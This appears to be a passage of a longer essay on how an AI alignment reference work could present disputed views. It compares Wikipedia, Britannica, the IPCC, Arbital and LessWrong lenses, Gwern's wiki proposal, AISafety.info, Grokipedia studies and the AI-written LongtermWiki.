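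Bandler (2026) reports in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* that Sanger denies canvassing. Sanger told 404 Media that a "mob" had removed him in a "kangaroo court" with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge. He has some grounds for complaint about procedure, because an administrator banned him before the discussion had been open for 72 hours, the minimum for such discussions. The ban was lifted, then reinstated after the 72 hours had passed. In the comments on Bri and colleagues' report, one editor argued that a reprimand and a short ban would have been enough. Another had voted for the ban because he thought Sanger was making credible threats to the safety of Wikipedia's editors.

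The stated reasons concern Sanger's conduct, not his proposal. But one volunteer in the discussion complained that Sanger had mostly tried to start a "right-wing/conservative pressure group", so some participants may have voted partly on his views. DT Next's *Editing ban* reports a nonpolitical criticism from Dariusz Jemielniak, a former trustee of the Wikimedia Foundation, who was surprised that Sanger had come back to tell others what to do rather than to edit.

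A ban on canvassing is sensible, since otherwise whoever has the most followers could win every vote. But the ban is harder on a minority, which has too few supporters on the site and can't easily recruit others. If an alignment encyclopedia copied the rule and did nothing else, its first group of editors would probably decide which views stayed in the minority. The editor should therefore recruit specialists on each side of a dispute, sending them all the same neutral invitation.

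### When adherents write their own entries

The eleventh edition of *Encyclopædia Britannica* (1910–1911) assigned its article on anarchism to Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and one of the best-known anarchists. Kropotkin defined anarchism as a theory of society without government, traced it back to ancient Greece, and described his own contributions as those of "the present writer". He gave opponents little space. Readers learned how an intelligent anarchist understood anarchism, which a hostile author would have had trouble explaining.

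Britannica's editor added a separately signed note to Kropotkin's article on anarchism. The editor explained that the public used the word "anarchist" loosely for people who committed murderous attacks, and that a philosophical anarchist would reject the connection. The editor then listed such attacks, since readers would expect to find them under that heading. This let Kropotkin keep control of his argument while the editor supplied what he had left out. The editor of an alignment reference work could do the same with a sceptic's entry on AI risk, adding a note on how many researchers agree and which experiments the sceptic doesn't discuss.

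Britannica was less careful with witchcraft. For the 1929 edition, it commissioned an article from Margaret Murray, an Egyptologist who believed that the people tried as witches in early modern Europe had belonged to a surviving pagan religion. Murray presented this theory without mentioning that other scholars explained the trials differently. Historians now reject it, but the article stayed in Britannica until 1969 and helped make the theory popular. A reader who noticed the author's name still couldn't have learned from the text that the theory was her own and disputed.

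Each article had a single author who believed in the position it presented. Readers of Kropotkin's knew they were hearing from an anarchist, while readers of Murray's probably thought they were reading settled history. An entry written by an adherent therefore needs a label in the text, such as "This entry presents the case that corrigibility is achievable, by a researcher who believes it", and a link to the opposing case.

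A printed debate can preserve a minority position that later gains acceptance. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart, but most American geologists rejected the idea. In 1926, the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on it in New York, and two years later it published the papers under their authors' names. One critic, Rollin Chamberlin, quoted the complaint that believing Wegener would mean forgetting 70 years of geology and starting again. But Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, who organized the symposium, was sympathetic to drift and wrote a long introduction and a reply to the critics. Wegener also contributed a short paper.

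Geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor provided new evidence. Critics at the symposium had reasonably objected that Wegener had no convincing account of what force could move a continent. But the volume preserved much more than a vote among the contributors would have, because readers in the meantime could find the case for drift in its supporters' own words and see which objection they still had to answer.

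### Panels that draft together

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. Teams of scientists draft each chapter and revise it after outside experts and governments comment. Government representatives then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present. Under the panel's procedures, authors are supposed to describe differing scientific views, especially if they matter to policy. But each team has to agree on one text, so a claim that divides its members may end up vague or disappear.

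The 2007 assessment shows how this can happen. It projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. These figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors thought scientists understood it too poorly to estimate. The summary stated this omission and warned that higher values were possible. But the previous report, from 2001, had given a range of up to 88 centimetres, so a reader who compared only the numbers could conclude that the danger had shrunk.

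In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that the search for agreement had drawn attention to the expected outcome and away from more extreme ones. Policymakers remember a number better than the warning beside it. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted panels to publish the range of views among their members, including disagreements. In the IPCC's defense, any figure its 2007 report gave for the ice loss it left out would have looked more certain than it was.

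The IPCC handled this better in its 2021 report, which gave a likely range for sea level rise and added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. An alignment entry could likewise give a main estimate of the risk of losing control of AI, with a separate sentence on the worst outcome that a serious group of researchers considers possible.

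The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the closest thing alignment has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, from February 2026. An advisory panel with members nominated by about 30 countries and international organizations commented on it, but the writers have the final say. The first full edition, in 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The second edition again says experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

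Attributing a position to "some experts" is more honest than giving a compromise estimate that nobody holds. But the phrase could mean three people or half the field, and readers can't look up the reasons of unnamed experts. A reference work has more room than an executive summary, so it can give the number of people who hold each position, name a representative of each, and cite the paper where that person argues for it.

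### Who speaks for the minority

| Format | Who presents the minority's case | How much space it gets | How it can gain ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Editors, who may all reject it | A share based on reliable sources | Its defenders publish in sources that editors accept |
| Sanger's equal-space rule | Editors, who attribute it to its holders | About as much as the majority | New support changes its label but not its space |
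| Signed survey | An author who may reject it | Whatever the author and editor think fair | A critic persuades the editor to ask for a revision |
| Adherent's signed entry | Someone who believes it | Nearly all of one entry | The editor commissions an entry before the view is popular |
| Panel report | Any adherents on the panel | Often a sentence or part of a range | New evidence or new members change the next edition |

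The formats differ most in what a minority has to do to be heard. On Wikipedia, it first has to persuade people who write reliable sources. This protects readers from cranks, but it could have limited coverage of the bacterial theory of ulcers for years. An entry written by an adherent needs only one editor willing to commission it, which helped Murray and would have helped Warren and Marshall, who proposed the bacterial theory.

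The editor of an alignment reference work can share decisions about a minority view with someone who holds it. That person should write or approve the passage explaining the view, because opponents often describe it badly. The editor should set the passage's length and state beside it how many specialists agree, because adherents tend to overestimate their support. If new evidence arrives, the editor can then change the count or the length without rewriting the argument.

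## Putting several versions on one page: Arbital and LessWrong

An editor who doesn't want to choose between the majority and minority accounts of a subject can publish both on the same page. Arbital, the wiki where Yudkowsky published much of his writing on alignment, let a page have several lenses, or alternative versions of the article, that readers could switch between. Few people wrote for the site, but LessWrong took over its pages and lenses in 2025 and still uses them.

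### What Arbital tried

Yudkowsky thought the web was a bad medium for explaining things. In *Eliezer's vision for Arbital*, he says that long essays and series of blog posts, which he had relied on for years, weren't good enough. According to the programmer Alexei Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018), Yudkowsky brought him an idea for something better in 2014. Andreev looked into earlier projects for organising knowledge online, found that basically all of them were dead, and said no. He reconsidered in January 2015 and wrote the software to Yudkowsky's design.

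The plan had five parts: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings and karma (a score for each user's reputation). Explanations came first. Each page would explain one concept and list the pages a reader needed to understand beforehand, and the software would use these lists to build a reading sequence for each person. A page could also have several versions, called lenses, for different readers. A page on probability, for example, could have one lens full of equations and another with pictures and simple arithmetic. Arbital asked authors to write the primary lens for the page's most likely readers and, for large subjects, to use a "mostly neutral" voice.

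The team mainly wanted to explain AI safety. But it feared that a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never win wide acceptance, so in 2016 it concentrated on mathematics. Anyone could propose edits to any mathematics page, according to Andreev's *Arbital features* (2015). At the site's peak, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages a week. The site had between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of them redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem.

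The team then turned to debate. Andreev's earlier plan, *Arbital* (2016), had argued that people benefit most from reading a discussion when they have a similar disagreement, and proposed bringing arguments about the same question together. The team rejected a tree of arguments, rebuttals and counter-rebuttals as too hard to read and too much work to maintain. Instead, it built "claims", pages that each stated one proposition. Users voted on a claim by giving a probability or saying how strongly they agreed. One claim, for example, was that a self-sustaining colony off Earth would protect humanity much better than equally well-funded disaster shelters. Bloggers could reuse a claim in several posts, so that everyone's votes ended up in one place.

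In *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), Andreev called claims "moderately successful" but said that the attempts at explanations and debate had both failed. Many good pages survive from this period. Yudkowsky wrote roughly a quarter of a million words, mostly about alignment. His colleague Nate Soares wrote a guide to logarithms, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also contributed. Arbital's index of pages by author lists Yudkowsky beside most of the alignment pages, while the volunteers wrote mostly about mathematics.

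### Why the writers didn't come

Andreev's two main colleagues left in early 2017. Andreev then tried to turn Arbital into a blogging platform, burned out, and closed the company. The postmortem attributes the failure to several mistakes, including features nobody used and disagreements over who made decisions, but mainly to a shortage of writers. People were enthusiastic about a site with intuitive explanations of mathematics, but lost interest when they had to write the explanations. Similarly, in Andreev's experience, people who said they would love a debate platform expected someone else to write the content, while they might leave a comment or two.

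Someone the team invited in 2016 explained in a reply to the postmortem why they never wrote anything. When they answered a question on a mathematics forum, a particular reader quickly thanked them, but an Arbital page had no specific reader and would bring little credit. They also didn't want their explanation to depend on other people's pages that they hadn't checked, or to fit somebody else's framing when they had a better one. A separate lens would have let them keep their own framing on one page, but the team wanted to join pages into sequences, so the next page might still have used the other framing.

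A founder of Czech Wikipedia's community thought Arbital had neglected what keeps volunteers on a wiki from day to day. On Wikipedia they work with other dedicated people, see others improve their text, and gain responsibility and influence. Arbital had someone working part-time on its community, but the site was hard to join. Visitors could only propose comments, which the page's owner had to approve. Several people said they had failed to get an account or been told about a waiting list. Andreev admitted the team had worried about trolls too early.

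Yudkowsky denied that Arbital had tested his plan. He said the team ran out of time before building the incentives he had designed for writers. Andreev estimated that the team had built perhaps 15% of Yudkowsky's design. Arbital's failure is therefore weak evidence against the full design, but a new alignment encyclopedia would start out much as Arbital did, with a few committed authors and no crowd of volunteers.

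### How LessWrong ranks the pages

The old site deteriorated after the company closed, and one reader found it so slow that they copied it all and published the copy as *Arbital scrape v2*. In February 2025, LessWrong's team moved the public pages to its own wiki with help from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded.

Lenses are now tabs at the top of a page. Anyone can propose changes, but the team set a higher bar for edits to the best imported pages, especially those in a "single author" voice. This protects the author's argument from well-meaning edits that would make it less clear. A critic who wants to change one of these pages substantially will therefore usually do better to write a new lens.

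Readers can "like" a page or any of its lenses. A like has the same weight as the user's strong vote, which counts for more if the user has more karma. LessWrong's list of concepts then ranks each page by its highest-scoring version. Here is how the rule would order three invented pages:

| Page | Score of main version | Scores of other lenses | Score used for ranking | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
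| Corrigibility | 30 | 55 and 12 | 55 | 1st |
| Power-seeking | 52 | None | 52 | 2nd |
| Reward hacking | 48 | 45 and 40 | 48 | 3rd |

Ranking by the main version would put corrigibility last. Adding all the scores would put reward hacking first, with 133 points against 97 for corrigibility and 52 for power-seeking. Using the highest score lets a new author raise a neglected page by writing one excellent lens, and weak lenses don't lower the page's rank. But a page gains nothing from a second good version, so the rule does little to reward someone who adds a fair statement of the opposing view to an already popular page.

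The weights also give established users a lot of influence. If an established user's like is worth 9 points and a newcomer's is worth 2, five established users would add 45 points to a lens, slightly more than 22 newcomers. Soon after the import, a member of LessWrong's team said that they and a colleague had gone through the pages together and accounted for much of the score so far. This is a sensible way to start a list that nobody has voted on, but it makes the ranking closer to an editor's selection than to a poll of readers.

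### Do the lenses disagree with each other?

LessWrong's designers argue that lenses solve the central problem of any wiki, which is deciding which edits to accept. An expert who reads a Wikipedia article may think they could write a much better one, but if they rewrite it, the previous author is likely to defend the old version and ask for a revert. With lenses, the expert can add a new version alongside the old one, and readers decide which they prefer. The designers also think wiki text tends to read as if a committee wrote it, and that lenses allow more individual authorship.

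There doesn't seem to be a public count of pages with more than one lens, but individual pages suggest how people use lenses. Andreev and Yudkowsky's *More about Arbital* (2016) has six tabs: Main, Wikipedia, Explanation, Blogging, Information and Discussion. They cover different parts of the project, and their contents don't conflict. Other pages have alternative versions for readers with different levels of knowledge. Arbital's index includes "Arithmetical hierarchy: If you don't read logic", and the introduction to Bayes' rule comes in a fast version for people who are good at mathematics and a slower guide for everyone else.

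The disputed alignment pages are less encouraging. In September 2025 the page on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence doesn't determine goals, had only one version. According to its history, the AI Alignment Forum's *Corrigibility* page, which comes from the same wiki, had a lens called "LW Wiki" at the time of the import, but that lens was apparently deleted. A handful of pages can't show how common lenses are, and a page with two opposing ones may exist somewhere, but pages like these are where readers would expect to find a dispute laid out in tabs.

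Such lenses are hard to find partly because Arbital's original rules did not allow authors to create a lens just to disagree with a page. In Arbital's example, someone who rejected a page's conclusion that people cause global warming could vote against it or write a separate page, but was told "just don't make it a lens." Sanger's competing articles would have broken this rule. LessWrong describes lenses more loosely, as "opinionated tabs", so a critic can now write one, but the pages imported from Arbital were written under the old rule.

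Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* shows what readers miss when a page has only one version. The page states clearly what the thesis does and doesn't assert, and separates a weak form (an agent with a given goal could exist) from a strong one (such an agent needn't be any more complicated or less efficient because of its goal). It then presents the arguments for the thesis and answers objections, including the view that truly understanding what is right would motivate any mind to do it. Yudkowsky lists several ways to deal with the conflict between this view and the thesis, and describes two of them as "No True Scotsman", the fallacy of redefining a word to exclude an awkward counterexample. Philosophers who hold the view would surely describe their position differently.

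LessWrong's recommended reading from Arbital also includes an argument against the thesis, but only in a page written to reply to it. When one user wanted to argue with that page and clicked the comment button, the article disappeared from view and a prompt invited the user to ask questions and propose changes. The user could have published a rival page, but that's a lot to ask of someone who only wants to challenge a few steps of an argument.

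### Gwern's proposal

In 2024, before the import, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wondered how to get people to write more pages and keep them up to date. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern answered with *Proposal* (2024), a design that combines a consensus voice with signed entries.

The top of each page would have a consensus entry that anyone could edit, under the usual wiki rules. Below it, the page would display entries by individual users, each labeled with the user's name and editable only by that user. Users could write their own account, criticise the consensus entry, collect links or add a short thought. Other people could reply underneath, as they do to a comment. The software might sort the entries by karma, but Gwern would hide the scores.

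On a page about corrigibility, the consensus entry could define the term and say that researchers disagree about whether corrigibility is unnatural. Below that entry, Yudkowsky could argue that it is and a critic could argue that it isn't, and neither could delete the other's text. Readers would come across both arguments by scrolling, whereas on LessWrong they have to click on a tab.

Users could also promote their own material into the consensus entry if nobody objects. Gwern's example of promoting a whole entry is "Reward is not the optimization target", an idea associated with the LessWrong user TurnTrout. TurnTrout could write a personal entry under that title without asking anyone. If the phrase became standard vocabulary, somebody could copy the text into a new consensus entry. The original would stay as a historical record, or an administrator could hide it.

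Gwern is pessimistic about simpler designs in which everyone has their own version of each article. People who dislike Wikipedia's need for consensus keep starting such wikis, and Gwern doesn't know of one that really succeeded. Wikis usually get so little editing that parallel versions each receive too little to be useful. The original editors abandon their versions, and then the whole wiki fails. Gwern counts Arbital as an example. Successful wikis tend to have one shared version of each page and a small group that does most of the editing, such as the few super-fans who write about a television series or a game.

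This observation covers only the cases Gwern knows, and most wikis of any kind probably fail. But it fits Andreev's account, and the proposal is meant to address the problem by making each contribution small. A user might link to a page in a comment, later add two sentences, and only much later write an essay. Gwern compares this to social media, where people end up writing far more than they planned.

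Habryka objected that people don't divide a subject into the same concepts. Collaborative wikis do well where the divisions are obvious. A video game's programmers created its enemies and levels, so everyone agrees on which pages the wiki needs. In other subjects, a personal wiki is valuable partly because its author chose the concepts. Gwern replied that a personal entry doesn't need a consensus entry above it. Anyone could invent a concept and write about it, and if nobody else took it up, the page would show only that entry.

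Gwern's reply gives every author a place to write, but readers may still not find the disagreement. Suppose one researcher writes an entry called "Corrigibility", and another thinks the word confuses two problems and writes about "Shutdown" and "Obedience". They disagree about the same systems, but their entries never appear on the same page. Alignment's vocabulary also changes quickly. LessWrong's team notes that people would now say "misgeneralization" for what Arbital calls a "context disaster". An editor has to notice such overlaps and link the pages, because neither author has much reason to.

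### One answer per question

AISafety.info avoids most of these difficulties by publishing one answer to each question. The site is a large FAQ run by a team led by Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Volunteers write and edit the answers together, and the team has collected questions in public threads where beginners can ask anything.

Its answer to *What is the orthogonality thesis?* covers some of the same ground as Yudkowsky's page in far fewer words. The answer explains that the thesis by itself implies only that a superintelligence with bad goals is possible, not that one is likely or that alignment is difficult. It presents this as the "weak" version and attributes the "strong form" to Yudkowsky in the text. A newcomer can therefore learn from one page which claim is more ambitious and who makes it.

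A shared answer is useful even to people who want the arguments, as a beginner's question from 2023 shows. The beginner could read one essay and conclude that everyone was going to die, then read another and conclude that everything was fine. They asked for an accessible explanation of where the two sides begin to diverge. Two opposing lenses would have reproduced the problem, because each author would have written another persuasive essay. The beginner needed a text that both sides accept as an account of their cruxes, and could have read the essays afterwards.

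A short answer, though, can state that Yudkowsky holds the strong form but can't fully explain his reasoning about how a mind with a strange goal would reflect on itself, let alone a philosopher's reply. Readers who want to judge the dispute for themselves still need the longer arguments.

### What parallel versions need

Parallel versions first need enough writers. Andreev reckoned that a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours. At that rate, 300 entries take 3,000 hours. A dozen volunteers who each give five hours a week could finish in 50 weeks, while two versions of everything would take them nearly two years, before anyone updated a page. But if only 40 of the entries are seriously disputed, adding a second version to those takes 400 hours, or about seven weeks. An editor should therefore save parallel versions for real disputes and use a single text for the rest.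 (The LongtermWiki project has AI write its entries, which changes the cost but not the need for someone to check them.)

People who hold the opposing views also have to put in the hours, and tabs for showing several versions won't help if the critics don't write theirs. Several people who replied to Andreev's postmortem pointed out that the team could have asked people to write before it built anything. An alignment editor can do that without new software by choosing five disputed claims and asking a supporter and a critic of each to write two pages in an ordinary shared document.

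A page with several versions also needs a default, because many readers will look only at the first one. On LessWrong the default isn't always the most popular version. *More about Arbital* opens on a tab with the number 4 beside it, apparently its score, while the tab called Wikipedia has 12. For a disputed subject, the best default is probably a short consensus entry of the kind Gwern proposes, setting out where the sides agree and disagree. If a single-author argument comes first, as on the orthogonality page, readers may take it for the reference work's own view and see every later version as an objection to it.

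The rule for changing the default is harder to get right. On Arbital, a new lens could become the primary one by collecting more likes. In Arbital's example, a badly written page about a television series had 150 likes, and a better version got 200 in a week and soon replaced it. Few lenses would manage this, because the default gets most of the readers. Suppose 300 people open a page each month, 5% of them like the default version, and 10% of the 300 also look at the second tab. The default gains 15 likes a month. To match that, the second version needs likes from half of its 30 readers, ten times the default's rate.

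Readers may also like whichever version they agree with. If 70% of them accept a claim, the version that defends it will usually win, however well the other side writes. A fairer test would be to ask people who have read both versions which one explained the dispute better, and let them vote separately on whether the claim is true. Arbital's claims feature was made for that second vote, and LessWrong has brought it back.

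Gwern would promote personal material to the consensus entry only if nobody objects. This condition works better for disputed claims than it may seem to. Somebody will always object to adding "corrigibility is unnatural" to the consensus entry, so that claim would stay in a signed one, while a definition that both sides use could be promoted. The condition needs a time limit and an editor to judge objections, or one stubborn user could block every promotion.

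The page also needs a rule for removing old versions. Gwern would let administrators edit or delete entries whose authors have left or won't cooperate. Deleting a critic's entry because it is old could look like censorship, so the editor should publish the rule in advance and apply it to both sides. For example, the editor could ask every author once a year whether their version still represents their view. If an author doesn't answer within two months, the editor would move the version to an archive, with its date and a link from the main page, and look for someone else who holds that position to write a new one.

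## Reference entries written by AI

Arbital failed mainly because too few people wrote for it. A language model can now draft an entry for a few dollars, so an editor who could never have commissioned 300 entries can generate them and start again if the results are poor.

AI-written drafts use the impersonal prose that readers associate with encyclopedias. On Wikipedia, people have had a chance to object to a sentence written this way. When a model writes "Most researchers consider corrigibility hard to achieve", no editors have argued over the sentence and no author has a reputation at stake. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, point out that Wikipedia leaves disagreements visible in its citations and edit histories, while a model resolves them as it generates the text. They also cite research in which fluent machine-written text made people more confident that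 it was accurate, even without any sign that someone had verified it.

English Wikipedia's editors decided in March 2026 to block text written by language models, after long and sometimes heated discussions, according to Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026). Their study of almost 25 years of edits also found that a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of the site's governance work. Those editors would have had little time to check large numbers of machine-written articles.

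### What Grokipedia copied and cited

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model Grok, opened on October 27, 2025 with 885,279 entries. Within three days, Triedman and Mantzarlis had copied 99.8% of them and begun comparing them with Wikipedia's articles of the same title for *What did Elon change?* (2025). Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, but did the study independently.

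The researchers cut each article into short overlapping passages and used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. A score of 1 means two lists point in the same direction. About 56% of Grokipedia's entries carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these averaged 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the rest. Some entries without the notice were also copies. The one on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's text word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

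Such scores say little about slant. Changing "warn" to "speculate" in an article on AI risk would barely move them.

Triedman and Mantzarlis then checked the citations against a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate 880 frequently discussed websites.

| Rating by Wikipedia's editors | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
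| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

These shares don't account for Grokipedia citing about twice as many sources per article as Wikipedia. For every 100 citations in Wikipedia, Grokipedia has around 200. About 15 of those are to reliable sites, compared with 13 in Wikipedia, and 11 are to unreliable ones, compared with 3. Grokipedia's unreliable sources include the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, which it cites 42 times.

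Musk complains that Wikipedia's editors choose biased sources, so a defender of Grokipedia could reject the editors' list as a measure of source quality. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Sites in the upper part of that scale received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Very poor sites received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia might suit alignment better than Wikipedia in one respect, since 19 of its 100 most-cited sites are academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

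The study also covered 2,056 articles that Wikipedia classes as controversial. Grokipedia's versions of these differed more from Wikipedia's than its other entries did. This shows where the model departed from the text that editors had negotiated, but not whether the new text was better.

### Which pages Grok rewrote

Hadad and colleagues studied which Wikipedia pages xAI had selected for Grokipedia and which of those Grok had rewritten. Popularity mattered most for selection. With other features held constant, a page with few views had a 0.5% chance of selection, compared with 83% for a page with very many views. Among the selected pages, Grok was more likely to rewrite those with many references and those where Wikipedia's editors had recently been reverting each other. Grok would therefore be more likely to rewrite a selected alignment page if it had a long bibliography and an ongoing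 dispute between editors.

They counted a page as rewritten if it lacked the notice crediting Wikipedia. The power station entry would have counted, so the rewritten group includes some plain copies. The link between rewriting and editorial conflict is still believable, because it agrees with what Triedman and Mantzarlis found by comparing the texts directly.

Hadad and colleagues compared the articles' structure by using software to extract the actors in each text and the relations between them, such as who accused or supported whom. The resulting networks were largely the same in both encyclopedias for articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The introductions also framed their subjects in broadly similar ways, but the amount of praise and conflict-related language differed on some topics. The direction of the difference is less clear, because Hadad and colleagues describe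 Grokipedia's language as more conflict-oriented and moralized, while a later paper summarises the same study as finding more praise and less emphasis on conflict in US politics.

If the same is true of alignment entries, a machine rewrite of an article on corrigibility would change the adjectives but name the same researchers and report the same dispute, so a critic looking for missing facts might find none.

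Readers of Grokipedia can propose corrections, which a language model accepts or rejects with an explanation. Someone whose edit is rejected on Wikipedia can ask other editors to review it, and they may disagree with the rejection, but Grokipedia readers have no one else to appeal to.

### Four AI judges

The largest comparison of the two encyclopedias' neutrality, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), used four language models to rate articles for bias. It covered 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023, had a sufficiently long article in both encyclopedias, and belonged to a party that political scientists had already rated on nine questions, such as economic policy and LGBT equality. Each model rated every article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor".

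Overall, 39% of the ratings of Grokipedia's articles found bias, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia. All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 |
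| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |

The direction of the gap is consistent, but its size depends heavily on one judge, Claude. The gap averages 9.2 points with Claude and 5.8 without it. It is hard to say what share of either encyclopedia is biased when Claude rates most Wikipedia articles as biased and DeepSeek rates about one in ten that way. All four judges gave the same rating only 24% of the time, though they seldom disagreed about whether an article was for or against its subject.

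Grokipedia was more favorable to politicians whose parties are on the economic right and less favorable to those whose parties support LGBT equality. Wikipedia slightly favored politicians whose parties support LGBT equality. The economic effect was the largest, but a typical difference between parties (one standard deviation) changed the rating by only 0.22 points on a scale from −2 to +2. Vlahos and colleagues report that ideology explains 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's. Both figures are too high because the calculation also includes differences between the judges.

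Agreement among four models is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who reached their views separately. The models have probably all learned from much the same web pages, including Wikipedia, and may have picked up their idea of neutral prose there. Vlahos and colleagues tested a narrower concern, that their instructions had influenced the ratings by defining neutrality much as Wikipedia does. They removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, and the judges gave the same rating 86% of the time. The definition therefore made little difference, but the test doesn't rule out that the models learned the same standard in training.

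Length is another problem, as it was when Greenstein and Zhu compared Wikipedia with Britannica. The Grokipedia articles in the sample averaged about 6,500 words (an earlier version averaged 15,500), and Vlahos and colleagues' main calculations don't adjust for length. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare the judges with human readers.

For an alignment editor, the most serious limit is that each judge saw one article at a time. A model can spot a loaded adjective this way, but it can miss an omission unless it already knows what the article should have contained. It might approve an even-toned entry on corrigibility that left out the best objection. AI judges would be more useful for marking sentences for a person to check. Grok's ratings suggest that even the model that wrote an entry can find some of its faults.

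### One biography, 32 errors

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, read Grokipedia's entry about himself. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, published by Nieman Lab in November, Adair (2026) found 32 errors in the 5,600-word entry, or about one every 175 words. The entry also explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Wikipedia's article on Adair has 700 words and no errors.

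Grok seems to have invented only seven of the 32. A second Grokipedia entry is wrong in another way, because it combines the journalist with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. Every detail in such an entry can have a real source even though the person it describes doesn't exist. Researchers use "alignment" in different senses, so a model could make a similar mistake by combining one researcher's definition with another's evidence that alignment is going well, and produce a paragraph that neither would accept.

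Both entries carried the label "fact-checked by Grok".

Adair nevertheless thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia. Wikipedia's biography of Adair is accurate, but it dwells on trivial events, leaves out larger ones and includes no criticism of Adair's work. Wikipedia's conflict of interest policy stops Adair from fixing this. Grok was good at finding details in obscure parts of the web and sometimes supplied context or balance that Wikipedia lacked. This suggests that an editor could use a model to search for what an entry has missed, then decide what to include. For an entry on Russell's warning about machines that follow instructions too literally, the model could look for replies from small workshops or in languages the editor can't read.

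Before choosing a model, an editor should find out how often it guesses when it lacks a fact. Suppose an entry needs 100 facts and the model can correctly supply 80. If it guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 20, the entry will contain 12 false statements and eight gaps. At 5%, it will contain only one false statement. A model that looks things up while writing should lack fewer facts, but an editor still can't tell from the prose which sentences are guesses. A low rate of guessing may therefore matter more in a reference work than slightly broader knowledge.

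### LongtermWiki

Ozzie Gooen's LongtermWiki applies the idea to AI safety, covering AI risks, organizations and funders. Language models write all of it, mostly through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Gooen estimates that a basic page costs $3 to $6 and a better one $10 to $30, so 300 basic pages would cost $900 to $1,800.

Gooen says the wiki is "somewhat opinionated" and tries to represent roughly the median view among longtermists and effective altruists. Longtermists think that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do, and effective altruists look for the ways of doing good that achieve the most. Someone who accepts both ideas will usually give great weight to even a small chance of human extinction. Many people who know AI well, including LeCun and the founders of Mechanize, would not start from that position, and few of the researchers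 in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk as their greatest worry.

Stating the viewpoint is better than hiding it, but the statement belongs on every page because most people arrive from a search engine and never see an announcement. Nobody polled longtermists on each subject, so the "median view" on a page is a model's impression of what they would say, and the wiki alone can't show whether that impression is accurate. These are unsigned arguing entries, like newspaper editorials but without an editorial board to agree on the position.

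The wiki puts a lot of emphasis on numerical estimates, models and diagrams, which are well suited to showing a crux. Suppose two researchers both give a 50% chance that advanced systems will seek power. One thinks safeguards would then fail 10% of the time and the other 60%, so their estimates of disaster are 5% and 30%. A diagram could show at a glance that they disagree only about safeguards. But Gooen warns that a percentage or grade without a citation may well be a guess by Claude. If Claude had guessed the 10% and the 60%, the diagram would show a precise disagreement that no two people were known to have.

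An entry can cite the right paper, copy a number from it accurately, and still misstate the finding. In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 48% of the participants who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among everyone who answered, the share was 57.8%. A wiki that wrote "48% of AI researchers" would be presenting the subgroup's figure as the figure for all respondents.

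The average estimates are as easy to mix up:

| What participants estimated | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if AI comes to outperform people at every task | 9% | 5% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| The same, with no time limit | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 19.4% | 10% |

All four means are in one paper, and "researchers put the risk at 14.4%" is true only if the time limit is included. A checker who only confirms that the link works and that the number appears on the page would miss all of these mistakes, so the checker also needs to read the survey question.

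LongtermWiki's future is unclear. Gooen has called it early and experimental, and described it as something between an official wiki and a personal project. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen announced a move to Google DeepMind to work on AI safety. This leaves the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), the nonprofit Gooen started in 2019, with no full-time employees. The announcement lists three QURI tools that will keep running and two that will close, but doesn't mention the wiki. Gooen also wrote about feeling constrained by compute budgets, so even cheap pages can add up to more than a small nonprofit wants to spend.

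### Who can answer for the text

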